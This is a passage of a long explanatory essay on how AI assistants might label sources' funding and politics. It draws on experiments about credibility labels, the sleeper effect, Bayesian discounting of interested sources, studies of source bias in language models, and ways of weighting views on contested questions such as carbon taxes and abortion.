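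The Ground News labels raised ratings when the headline suited the reader's politics, but readers discounted them when it didn't. The labels also worked less well for conservatives than for liberals and moderates. Overall, people rated headlines with these labels as more accurate than headlines without any, which is strange because slant and accuracy are different things. A label may simply make a headline look as if somebody has checked it. (Despite the paper's title, Ground News raised average accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT did.)

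Other labels can make people less careful. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to judge the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. People who believed a human had written the comments rated the fallacious ones 3.35 out of 5 on average, while people who saw no label rated them 2.40. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. The labels concerned human or AI authorship, not politics, but a respectable description such as "an independent research institute" might reassure readers in the same way.

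NewsGuard's ratings have had a much more realistic test. For *News Credibility Labels Have Limited Average Effects on News Diet Quality and Fail to Reduce Misperceptions* (2022), Kevin Aslett and colleagues surveyed 3,337 Americans and tracked the browsing of 968 of them. They encouraged some people to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which put reliability ratings beside links in search results and social media feeds. After three weeks, the team found no detectable average change in how much people read unreliable sites, and ruled out even small effects on belief in popular false claims about Covid-19 and Black Lives Matter. There was only suggestive evidence of improvement among the people who had been reading the most misinformation.

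That is the closest available evidence on the ratings that NewsGuard now shows inside ChatGPT and Gemini, which no published experiment seems to have tested. They could work better than the older ones, because a rating next to a citation bears on a claim the user has just read, or worse, because many users largely ignore citations. In either case, people who pay for the extension probably worry about unreliable sites already. A reliability rating would also leave out Larkfield's stake in wages.

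Knowing that industry funded a study can make doctors trust it less, even when the study is rigorous. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American physicians summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The summaries varied in the trial's rigor and in whether industry or the government's National Institutes of Health had funded it. Physicians were about half as willing to prescribe a drug if industry had funded the trial. They preferred rigorous trials to weak ones, but industry funding counted against both by a similar amount. Some distrust is reasonable because drug companies stand to gain from favorable results, but a rigorous design should have reduced it.

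An assistant's label is also a judgement by an AI system, and people tend to follow such judgements even when they are wrong. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports on AI fact-checkers that told people whether headlines were true. Correct verdicts had a medium to large effect on trust in the headlines, and incorrect ones had a small to medium effect. A false label could therefore do more damage than a missing one, because many readers would believe an assistant that wrongly called an independent group "industry-funded".

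### Why the results conflict

These studies seem to disagree about whether labels inform people, make no difference or encourage prejudice. Part of the disagreement comes from how much attention people pay to the labels. In a survey experiment, people look at a label because there is little else on the screen, whereas Aslett's participants could ignore the ratings as they went about their day. An assistant's users probably pay an amount of attention somewhere in between, depending largely on whether the label is in the text or next to a link.

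A label's effect also depends on how well readers can judge the claim for themselves. Most people have some sense of whether a headline is absurd. They have much less idea how many jobs a $17 minimum wage would eliminate, so a label on such an estimate might have more influence, whether helpful or misleading.

The fear that partisans ignore arguments their party's leader opposes is probably exaggerated. In *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand gave 4,531 Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leader's position often influenced people more than the arguments did, but the arguments had about the same effect whether or not people were told the leader's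 position.

This suggests that a reader can trust Larkfield less because of its funding and still consider its reasons. The evidence is indirect, because the participants learned where their leader stood, not that the arguments came from an opponent. Hoq and colleagues' results suggest that distrust of the person making an argument may be harder to set aside.

A short factual description of a source's interest seems more likely to help than to harm, provided the reader also learns something about the evidence. The case for one-word political labels is weaker, because partisans can use them to decide whom to believe.

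### The sleeper effect

These results concern what people believe straight after reading, and the effect of a label may fade. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on questions such as whether anyone could build an atomic submarine. Some students thought the article came from a trusted source, such as the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, while others thought it came from a distrusted one, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately afterwards, a net 23% of readers had moved toward the article's position when the source was trusted, compared with 7% when it was distrusted, but this gap had disappeared four weeks later.

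In the sleeper effect, a message becomes more persuasive over time because the reason to doubt it has faded. People seem to lose the connection between the claim and its source, though many of the students could still name the source. A month later, a user might remember the claim that a higher minimum wage eliminates 400,000 jobs, and remember that restaurant chains fund the Larkfield Institute, but not connect the two.

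The effect was hard to reproduce for decades, and it doesn't always occur. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín combined the available experiments. They found that the effect was stronger when the arguments and the reason for doubt both made a strong first impression, when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for doubt came after the message.

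None of those experiments involved an AI assistant, but some assistants' answers match these conditions worryingly well. Someone who asks about the minimum wage is presumably interested in it, and the assistant may give a striking number first and mention who funds its source afterwards.

### Where the label should go

No published experiment seems to have moved a funding label around inside an AI answer, so any advice on this is an inference from the studies above. They favour putting the label in the text, before the claim:

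> The Larkfield Institute, a policy group that restaurant chains fund, estimates that a $17 minimum wage could cost up to 400,000 jobs.

Very few people would see a label on the linked page or in a panel that opens with a click. A label in brackets after the claim is easier to see, but putting the source after the claim favours a sleeper effect.

If the label comes first, some readers will stop taking the estimate seriously as soon as they reach "restaurant chains". Holding the label until the end would lead readers to judge Larkfield's estimate more fairly at first, but a month later they might remember the number without the label. It is better to keep the label first and follow the estimate with a sentence on how Larkfield reached it and how it compares with others. The physicians in Kesselheim's study responded to a trial's rigour as well as its funding, so readers can use both kinds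 of information when they get both.

An assistant shouldn't open with one side's number and leave the other estimates for the last paragraph. Xu and colleagues' result is a reason to avoid this, although they varied the position of a whole summary on a page, not of a sentence in an answer.

If an assistant labels one source as having a stake in the issue, it should label the others that do in the same answer. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that when some false headlines carried warnings, people were more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. By the same logic, an answer that mentions Larkfield's restaurant funding but introduces a union's estimate as "a recent study" may make the union look disinterested.

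In a long conversation, a user may return to the 400,000 figure many questions after the label appeared. Herbert Kelman and Carl Hovland found in 1953 that the gap in persuasiveness between trusted and distrusted speakers came back when they reminded listeners who the speaker was. An assistant that repeats the figure should therefore mention the restaurant chains again.

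## How far should a source's politics lower confidence in its claims?

An assistant has to decide how much to believe the fictional Larkfield Institute's estimate of up to 400,000 lost jobs before it tells anyone that restaurant chains fund the institute. If it ignores the funding, it may repeat a number that Larkfield published mainly because restaurants like it. But if it rejects every source with a stake in the issue, it will have little to say about wages.

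### Two arguments about who is speaking

One argument holds that the speaker is irrelevant:

1. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them.
2. Who presents the argument affects neither of these things.
3. So who presents it has no bearing on whether it is sound.

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. An example is saying that Larkfield's estimate must be wrong because restaurants paid for it.

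The other argument starts from the reader's position:

1. A reader who can't check a claim has to rely on the word of whoever makes it.
2. A speaker's word supports a claim only if the speaker is likelier to make it when it is true than when it is false.
3. A speaker who gains when people believe a claim is likelier to make it even when it is false.
4. So the speaker's interest reduces the support that its word gives the claim.

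Both arguments are good, and they conflict only if someone adds to the first that readers should never consider the source. That addition assumes readers can judge every premise for themselves. Larkfield's report might argue that restaurants with thin profit margins can't absorb a large pay rise, and a reader can follow that reasoning and check it for flaws, whoever wrote it. But the figure of 400,000 comes from a statistical model that few readers could assess, so most have to take it on trust.

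Economists tend to say that claims should be judged on content alone, but the source also affects their judgments. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to rate statements by prominent economists, and randomly varied the names attached to them. Agreement fell when a less mainstream name replaced a mainstream one, and also when there was no name. Yet 82% of participants said that only the content of a statement should matter.

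In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He imagines someone sitting in a parked car with closed eyes, listening to a stranger describe the passing traffic. The listener can reasonably believe the stranger at first, but loses that reason after opening their eyes and seeing that the stranger is blindfolded, even though the descriptions haven't changed.

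Under Goldman's narrow rule about bias, a novice may trust one expert over another if there is excellent evidence that the other is biased, no such evidence about the first, and nothing else to go on. On the minimum wage, there is often such evidence about both experts, since a union has as much at stake as a restaurant chain. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when every expert may have an interest, and suspects that this is usually the case.

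The third condition often fails too. Goldman lists four other kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and track records. He thinks track records may be the most useful, because a prediction that only an expert could make, such as the date of an eclipse, becomes easy for anyone to check later. An assistant could compare what Larkfield forecast before a state last raised its minimum wage with what happened, although job losses are much harder to observe than eclipses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices can reliably judge which expert to trust.

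The philosopher Douglas Walton argued in *One-Sided Arguments* (1999) that bias isn't always a fault, but becomes one when someone argues for one side while appearing to weigh both. Everyone expects a lawyer to argue for the client, and on this view a restaurant lobby that campaigns under its own name is also doing nothing wrong. Partisan websites that pose as local newspapers are at fault because they hide their bias. Walton also held that showing a source is biased weakens the case for its claim but doesn't refute it.

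### The discount in numbers

Suppose someone starts out thinking that a policy is as likely to work as not. A neutral body studies the policy. It will report that the policy works with probability 0.8 if it does and 0.2 if it doesn't. An advocate of the policy will report that it works with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.6 if it doesn't. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives

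belief that the policy works = a / (a + b)

where a is the probability of getting that report if the policy works, and b is the probability of getting it if the policy doesn't work.

| Who reports | What they report | a | b | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral body | It works | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Advocate | It works | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Neutral body | It doesn't work | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
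| Advocate | It doesn't work | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A favorable report from the advocate still raises confidence in the policy by 0.1, a third as much as one from the neutral body. Someone who became less confident in the policy because an advocate praised it would be committing the genetic fallacy.

The advocate's report of failure is as strong as the neutral body's, because the advocate's bias gives it a reason to over-report success but not failure. When either one reports failure, failure is four times as likely as success. An assistant should therefore discount only the claims that suit the source. If Larkfield found that a $17 minimum wage would cost hardly any jobs, an assistant should take this at least as seriously as the same finding from a university. *Expert Disagreement* (2017), a column on risk communication, similarly advises anyone trying to persuade sceptics to pick an expert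 who leans the other way.

A claim that goes against its source's interest deserves more confidence only if the assistant has identified that interest correctly. When Amazon supported a $15 federal minimum wage, it had already raised its own starting pay to $15, and a higher minimum would mostly have raised its competitors' costs. An assistant that considered only Amazon's size as an employer might mistake that support for a statement against its own interest.

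An assistant can tell from a source's politics which claims suit the source, but not how much to lower confidence in them. That depends mostly on b, the chance that the source reports success when the policy has failed. A conservative think tank with demanding reviewers might have a lower b than a nonpartisan one with careless methods. Nobody seems to have measured b for real think tanks, so an assistant can't calculate how much to discount Larkfield's claims. It can still apply the same standard to a union as to an employers' group, and avoid treating "conservative" or "progressive" as a measure of accuracy.

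Readers also need to know that the source is an advocate. Someone who mistakes it for a neutral body will have 0.8 confidence in its claim when the report justifies only 0.6.

Counting sources can mislead in the same way. If five advocates studied the policy independently and all reported success, belief should rise to 0.88, but if one did the study and four copied it, belief should stay at 0.6. Goldman proves that when a second source would repeat the first just as readily whether the claim was true or false, its agreement adds no evidence. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind this isn't always true. The principle still seems safe enough to apply to websites that paste in a press release.

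An advocate's claim is more credible when an opposing advocate agrees with it. If an equally biased opponent reports that the policy failed, the two reports cancel out and belief that the policy works returns to 0.5. But if the opponent also reports that it works, belief rises to 0.86, higher than after a neutral report alone. A fact that both the restaurant lobby and the unions accept is therefore a good basis for an answer, as long as one side didn't copy it from the other.

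Open data and methods shrink the discount because they make a false report riskier for the advocate. If the advocate expects critics to rerun its analysis, it might report a false success with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6, and a reported success would then raise belief to 0.75. Once somebody has rerun the analysis, readers no longer depend on the advocate's word for the calculation, but data that nobody has checked gives less reassurance. Publishing one study's data also doesn't reveal other studies that the advocate ran but didn't publish.

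### Evidence that money affects findings

Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, most of it about whether the drugs were worth their cost. In that study, 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have funded analyses of the drugs they expected to do well, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone distorted a result. Either way, the published studies lean towards the drugs, so readers face much the same problem.

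The gap can be even larger when a whole industry is under threat. In 1998, when governments were deciding whether to restrict smoking in public places, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined review articles on passive smoking. They found that 94% of reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of other reviews.

Official bodies also have interests. In *Fifty Shades of QE* (2021), Brian Fabo and colleagues compared studies of quantitative easing, in which central banks create money to buy bonds. Central banks' own researchers found larger benefits for output and inflation than academics did, and those who found larger effects on output had better careers afterwards. The banks have information that academics lack, so they may be partly right. But an assistant that gives government bodies the most weight, like the models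 Schuster and colleagues tested, would favor the banks' findings over the academics' when it should perhaps discount them.

### The dispute over researchers' politics

The evidence on political views is weaker. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and some experiments on peer review are consistent with this. In one, psychologists reviewed a paper about students who had occupied a campus building. The versions differed only in their findings, and left-leaning reviewers rated the paper more highly when it found that the activists were doing better than other students. In another, Norwegian researchers rated the same study design more highly when its conclusion suited the liberal left.

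These experiments concern how researchers judge other people's work, whereas Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, examined researchers' own findings. They reanalysed an experiment that Breznau had helped run. In it, 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Beforehand, the 158 researchers had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

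Of the estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% from pro-immigration teams. The average estimates were close, at −0.019 and 0.014 respectively, but the gap grew to 0.085 after adjustments for the researchers' disciplines and experience. That is enough to move an estimate from the 16th percentile of the results to the 63rd. Five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap, including whether to count all the immigrants living in a country or only those arriving each year. Other participants reviewed the designs without knowing which teams had made them, and rated those from moderate teams highest.

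If this is right, open data helps less than one would hope. Every team had the same data, and the bias would lie in which reasonable design each team chose, so a critic who reran any one analysis might have found nothing wrong with it.

But Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) argue in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* that the finding depends on a coding error. The original analysis compares teams with others from similar disciplines, so a team that is alone in its category drops out. They say this removed 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer significant when those estimates are restored. They also tried 84 versions of the analysis and found no significant effect in 81, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*.

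In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and stand by their conclusions. They had already run 883 models of their own, and 88.2% showed an effect, though by a looser test of significance. The two pairs of researchers have run nearly a thousand models on the same data and reached opposite conclusions about whether researchers' choices determine their results.

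The interests of the four researchers don't settle the dispute. Campaigners for tighter borders often cite Borjas's work on immigration and wages. Breznau co-wrote the original paper on the experiment, and his new finding contradicts it, which counts slightly in the new finding's favour. The critics, Auspurg and Bruderl, also have an earlier position to defend. In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (2021), they blamed the spread of results on a vague research question.

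The critics seem to have the better case on the evidence. The raw averages were close together, only 9 of the 71 teams were anti-immigration, and the link depends heavily on how one groups the disciplines. The experiment is also an odd test of political bias, because it isn't obvious which result a pro-immigration researcher would want. As a reader of the blog pointed out, some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare. An assistant shouldn't lower its confidence in an economist's estimate because of this study.

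### How models react to a name

A fair reader would lower confidence in a claim more when it suits the person making it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that models did something close to the opposite. They had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as lockdowns, health care and Taiwan. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten descriptions of the statement's author, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

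Average agreement was above 90% when no author was given. It fell when the author was given as "a person from China", most of all for DeepSeek's model, which is itself Chinese. On international relations, agreement dropped by about 24 points for that model, about 14 for Grok 2, and under 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was given as "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". The model explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle.

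A Chinese citizen who supports Taiwan's independence is contradicting the government, possibly at some risk. Grok 2 made a similar mistake with a proposal for universal health care. It gave the proposal 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA", because the idea didn't match the American system. Germani and Spitale suggest that models infer what someone from a country is supposed to think and then judge the statement from that viewpoint. If models treat organisations in the same way, they might discount a Larkfield report that found few job losses, even though they should trust that report more than Larkfield's others. But the study tested nationalities, not organisations, and all four models are now well out of date.

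For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), Khan, Amani and colleagues had models choose one of three articles about each of 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that sets left, centre and right coverage side by side. Most of the larger models chose right-leaning articles less often even when the outlets' names were hidden, and showing the names widened the gap. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices shifted with them, and models chose right-leaning articles more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

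Some preference among outlets is reasonable, since some check their facts more carefully, and Khan and colleagues don't say whether the preferences they found are desirable. But the models were given the full articles, so the outlet's name should have mattered less than it did. The models also seem to recognise names unevenly. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check to other outlets 80% of the time when given its full name, but only 53% when given its X handle.

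Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes increased their tilt towards left-leaning and centrist outlets. In a separate test of choices between Amazon sellers, telling GPT-4.1-Nano to focus on price raised how often it chose the cheapest from 48.4% to 70%. This suggests that "check who paid for the study and whether the result suits them" might work better in a system prompt than "be unbiased", though the researchers didn't test that kind of instruction.

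A text's stated source seems to affect models' judgments less when they can find the fault themselves. Nahar and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the comments from their experiment on logical fallacies. People had judged bad reasoning less harshly when they thought a human had written it, but the three models' ratings hardly changed with the authorship label. The models might still react to political labels.

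Repetition can still sway models, an error Goldman warns against in his proof, but retraining may fix this. Schuster and colleagues retrained models and removed up to 79.2% of the effect of repetition while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences among sources.

### Chatbots' ratings of think tanks

The best-known evidence on think tanks comes from one of them, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). For *AI Models Rate ‘Right’ Think Tanks Lower in Terms of Morality, Objectivity* (2025), AEI asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek to score 26 American think tanks out of 5 on twelve criteria. Centre-left groups averaged 3.9 across all twelve, left and centre-right groups 3.4, and right-wing groups 2.8. The gaps between centre-left and right-leaning groups were wide on the criteria AEI emphasised.

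| Criterion | Centre-left | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Research quality | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Moral integrity | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, reported that the chatbots favoured "leftist" think tanks, which doesn't quite match the scores. The centre-left group, which includes Brookings and Third Way, scored highest, and the left-wing groups scored no better than the centre-right ones.

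AEI was one of the right-leaning groups that the models rated, and it argues that low ratings make think tanks lose citations, invitations and money, so the finding is convenient for it. But anyone can put the same questions to the same models, so there is little reason to doubt the scores themselves, though AEI's explanation of them warrants more skepticism.

AEI takes the scores as evidence of ideological bias in the models. They could also mean that the right-leaning groups on its list do worse research, or that the models are repeating reputations learned from the web. AEI points out that models from different companies largely agreed, and concludes that the bias comes from the models' underlying behaviour. The models would also agree if the groups differed in quality, or if the models had been trained on the same criticism of those groups. Media Bias/Fact Check's *American Enterprise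 Institute*, for example, rates AEI's factual reporting as "mixed" because AEI has minimised the scientific consensus on climate change. A model that had learned from such pages would mark AEI down whether or not the rating was fair.

Separating these explanations would take a measure of quality that doesn't come from a model, and some fields have one. CEEP's *Ranking Think Tanks in Education Policy* (2025), from a research centre at Indiana University, ranked education think tanks separately by influence and expertise. Conservative groups did well on influence, while the expertise ranking was more ideologically mixed. Expertise isn't the same as accuracy, but comparing models' ratings with such a ranking could at least show whether models underrate conservative groups that have expertise.

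The ratings also poorly predict how a model uses an actual report. Schuster and colleagues compared the sources that models called more credible with the sources they relied on when facts conflicted. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models significantly preferred one source when asked and the other in practice. Models' ratings also do not follow expert opinion especially closely. According to *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025), Yang and Menczer found a correlation of only 0.54 between ChatGPT's credibility ratings of news outlets and those of human experts.

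Perceived political bias can make people less willing to accept a correction from an assistant, too. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive.

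## When does a question need more than one side, and how much room should each get?

An assistant can judge every source fairly and still mislead people if it misrepresents whether a question is settled. Suppose it finds one page by a climate scientist and another by a lobby group that denies humans are warming the planet. Even after discounting the group's claims because of its interest in the issue, the assistant still has to decide whether to mention them and how much space to give them. Teachers face a similar problem when they decide which questions to teach as settled and which to leave open. Philosophers of education have argued about how they should decide since the early 1980s.

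### Three tests from the classroom

Robert Dearden set out the problem in 1981, and Michael Hand has done the most to develop it. Hand calls teaching "directive" when the teacher means to persuade pupils of a particular answer, and "nondirective" when the teacher presents the possible answers as impartially as possible.

Under the behavioural test, a question is controversial if a fair number of people disagree about it. Dearden and Hand rejected this as a sufficient test because people often disagree about things that have a perfectly good answer (Anders and Shudak, 2016, *Criteria for Controversy*). Petrovic (2016) points out in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy* that the test would make the Holocaust controversial because a few people deny it. Hand has also complained, in Tes' *Some topics are not open to debate*, about classroom materials that treat nearly everything as open to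 interpretation. Some teachers had ended up treating bullying as having two sides.

Hand prefers the epistemic test. Dearden, quoted in EdUHK's *Seminar* (2025), defines a question as controversial when people can hold opposing views on it without any of those views being "contrary to reason". Hand argues that schools exist to make pupils more rational, and that rational people accept a claim only when the evidence is good enough.

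Under the political test, a moral question is controversial if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equal rights, don't imply an answer to it. Hand replies that public values limit what a state may force on people, and teaching isn't force. Aldridge (2026), in *Reading Task*, a guide to Hand's work, gives the example of healthy eating. The state shouldn't dictate what people eat, but a school can reasonably teach that vegetables are good for them.

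The table applies the tests to three questions.

| Question | Do many people disagree? | Can informed people reasonably disagree? | Do public values leave it open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the climate warming through human action? | Yes | No | Yes, but values can't settle a question of fact |
| Is a carbon tax worth its cost? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Should abortion be legal? | Yes | Yes | That is part of the dispute |

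Only the epistemic test gives a sensible answer on global warming. In surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, more than a quarter of Americans have said that warming is caused mostly by natural changes. But in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews the research, called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet.

The carbon tax passes all three tests. Someone can accept every finding of climate science and still think the tax would cost too much, hurt poor households or achieve little unless China adopts one too.

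The political test is hard to apply to abortion because both sides appeal to the same public values. One side cites a woman's liberty and equality, and the other cites the equal right to life of the unborn. Constitutions don't help much either. Ireland's protected the unborn until voters repealed the clause in 2018, France's has guaranteed the freedom to have an abortion since 2024, and the US Supreme Court found a right to abortion in 1973 and withdrew it in 2022. An assistant that took public values from the law would have to treat the question as settled one way in some places and the opposite way in others. Anders and Shudak make a similar point about divorce, which the public first condemned, then argued over, and now mostly accepts.

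The epistemic test also has a serious weakness, because somebody has to decide what is "contrary to reason". Petrovic reports Brett Bertucio's argument that in practice the powerful decide, so the test ends up the same as the behavioural one. Anders and Shudak would instead ask whether the authoritative experts in the relevant fields agree. This is easier to check and works well for warming, but it works badly for abortion. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about four in five said that abortion in the first three months is permissible. Few opponents of abortion would accept that this settles the matter, and they have a point, since moral philosophers can't demonstrate their expertise the way astronomers can by correctly predicting an eclipse.

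Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy propose that teachers leave a question open whenever it has "traction in the political sphere", for example on ballots or in party platforms, even if the evidence has settled it. Hand discussed this proposal in the 2025 seminar and asked whether such questions deserve an exception. The proposal has some merit in a classroom, where a teacher who takes sides on an election issue may lose the trust of many parents. But it would be a bad rule for an assistant, because any party could reopen a settled question of fact by campaigning on it.

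The epistemic test therefore seems the best of the three, at least on questions of fact. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, rejects Hand's two main arguments for it but keeps the test for "momentous" claims, where a false belief does serious harm. Whether a vaccine is safe would be an example. Tillson also objects that Hand's distinction depends on what the teacher intends, so two teachers could behave identically and only one of them would be at fault. That objection matters less for assistants, since anyone can judge an answer by its wording.

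Some evidence suggests that models follow something closer to the behavioural test. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) asked several models for a yes or no on a range of topics, and they nearly always gave one. The clear exceptions were abortion and LGBT rights, on which they sometimes gave a balanced reply, though no model did so more than 11% of the time on any topic. Both topics plainly make people angry. Abortion also passes the epistemic test, but Hand argues that the morality of homosexuality doesn't, because he finds no reasonable argument on one side.

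### One question, several parts

"Should we have a carbon tax?" raises several questions that need different treatment. Whether carbon dioxide from fuel warms the planet is a question of fact, and an assistant should simply answer it. How much a tax of $50 a tonne would cut emissions is a prediction, so the assistant should give the range of estimates and explain why they differ. How much people today should pay to protect people born in 2100 is a question of values, so the assistant should set out the main positions and say who holds them.

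*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of types of bias in news, traces false balance to confusion between facts and opinions. Presenting both sides is a good rule for opinions, but journalists go wrong when they apply it to facts that anyone can check. The opposite mistake is to treat a policy as settled because some of the facts are. *Both sides should separate misinformation*, a blog post on the climate debate, criticises progressives who dismiss reasoned objections to climate policies as "denial", and conservatives who mix such objections with actual denial, which makes the objections easy to dismiss.

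Experts can agree on one part of a question and have no special authority on another. More than 3,500 American economists have signed a statement calling a carbon tax the most cost-effective way to cut emissions on the scale needed. The Climate Leadership Council, which organised it, campaigns for such a tax and has had oil company backers. The statement is strong evidence that a tax costs less than other ways of making the same cuts, but weaker evidence that the cuts are worth making, because that depends partly on how much the signatories care about the future.

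Sometimes one number depends on both facts and values. The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the harm done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. US officials put it at about $1 to $7 during Donald Trump's first term, while the Environmental Protection Agency's main estimate in 2023 was about $190. Newer research explains part of the increase, but much of it comes from choices about whether to count harm outside the United States and how steeply to discount future harm. At a discount rate of 7% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $1.15 today, compared with $138 at 2%. An assistant that quotes either estimate as fact has taken a position, probably without noticing, on what Americans owe to foreigners and to people not yet born.

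The abortion debate has factual parts too. Some opponents say that abortion raises the risk of breast cancer, but the US National Cancer Institute reviewed the research in 2003 and concluded that it doesn't. Some supporters say that women have abortions late in pregnancy only for medical reasons, but interviews with women who had them contradict this. An assistant can correct both claims and still leave open whether abortion should be legal.

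### Four ways to divide the room

When a question has more than one side, an assistant could give every view equal room, or divide the room by public support, expert support or the strength of the evidence. These rules can produce very different answers. Suppose a user asks how much a carbon tax of $50 a tonne would cut emissions, and the assistant finds one opinion poll, one survey of economists and 17 studies. The numbers here are invented.

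| View | Public (1,000 people) | Economists (50) | Strong studies | Weak studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cut | 300 | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| Small cut | 250 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| No cut | 450 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If a strong study counts three times as much as a weak one, a 300-word answer would divide as follows.

| View | Equal | Public support | Expert support | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
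| Large cut | 100 words | 90 | 168 | 91 |
| Small cut | 100 words | 75 | 120 | 182 |
| No cut | 100 words | 135 | 12 | 27 |

If an answer divides its room by public support, "no cut" gets the most. If it goes by expert support, "large cut" does, and if it goes by strength of evidence, "small cut" does. Readers of these three answers would come away with different ideas of what the tax does.

Giving each view equal room can favor one side, depending on how the views are counted, even though it sounds the most neutral. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that under equal weighting, splitting one view into two increases its influence although nobody has changed their mind. If the assistant listed "large cut within five years" and "large cut within twenty years" separately, the camp favoring a large cut would get 150 words instead of 100.

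Dividing the words by evidence also requires someone to judge how much more a strong study should count than a weak one. If it counted ten times as much, "no cut" would get about 10 words instead of 27. Still, dividing by evidence is the right rule in principle for facts and predictions, since the user asked what the tax would do, not what people think it would do. Expert support is a reasonable substitute when the assistant can't assess the studies itself. In the invented tally, though, the economists are more optimistic than the best studies, and a good answer would point this out.

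Polls are a poor guide to facts, but they can show which value positions people hold. In a 2024 Pew survey, about a quarter of Americans wanted abortion legal in all cases and fewer than one in ten wanted it illegal in all cases, so most were somewhere in between. An answer that covers only the two extremes leaves out that majority. But an assistant shouldn't give a moral argument twice the room just because twice as many people accept it. It seems fairer to give the main positions roughly equal room and report the poll figures separately.

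Public disagreement is sometimes worth reporting even when experts agree. The philosopher Emily Robertson, as summarized on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, distinguishes disputes among experts from disputes between experts and the public. The dispute over human-caused warming is of the second kind. An assistant can accurately report that many Americans doubt that humans are causing warming without implying that scientists are divided.

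An assistant that merely reflects the pages it retrieves follows a fifth rule, which gives the most room to whoever publishes the most. Few people would choose this rule deliberately, and it favours organisations that can pay people to write.

### Due weight and due impartiality

Wikipedia has the best-known rule for how much room to give each view. Its editors must represent the significant views in reliable sources, in proportion to how prominent each view is in those sources. A view's popularity with the public or editors doesn't count. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, suggested a rough test in 2003. If a majority holds a view, editors should be able to find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, they should be able to name prominent supporters. A view held by a tiny minority belongs in an article about that view, if anywhere. For this reason, the article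 on the Earth doesn't discuss modern flat-earthers, who have their own article.

Wikipedia's policy also warns that attribution can make a fringe view look equal to a consensus. Its example is a sentence saying that the Holocaust was a programme of extermination "according to Simon Wiesenthal", but that David Irving disputes this. Wiesenthal hunted Nazis and Irving denies the Holocaust, so the sentence reads as a disagreement between two men. Naming a source usually helps the reader, but naming one speaker for each side can hide the fact that almost every historian agrees with Wiesenthal. When there is a consensus, an assistant should state the fact plainly or say how many experts agree.

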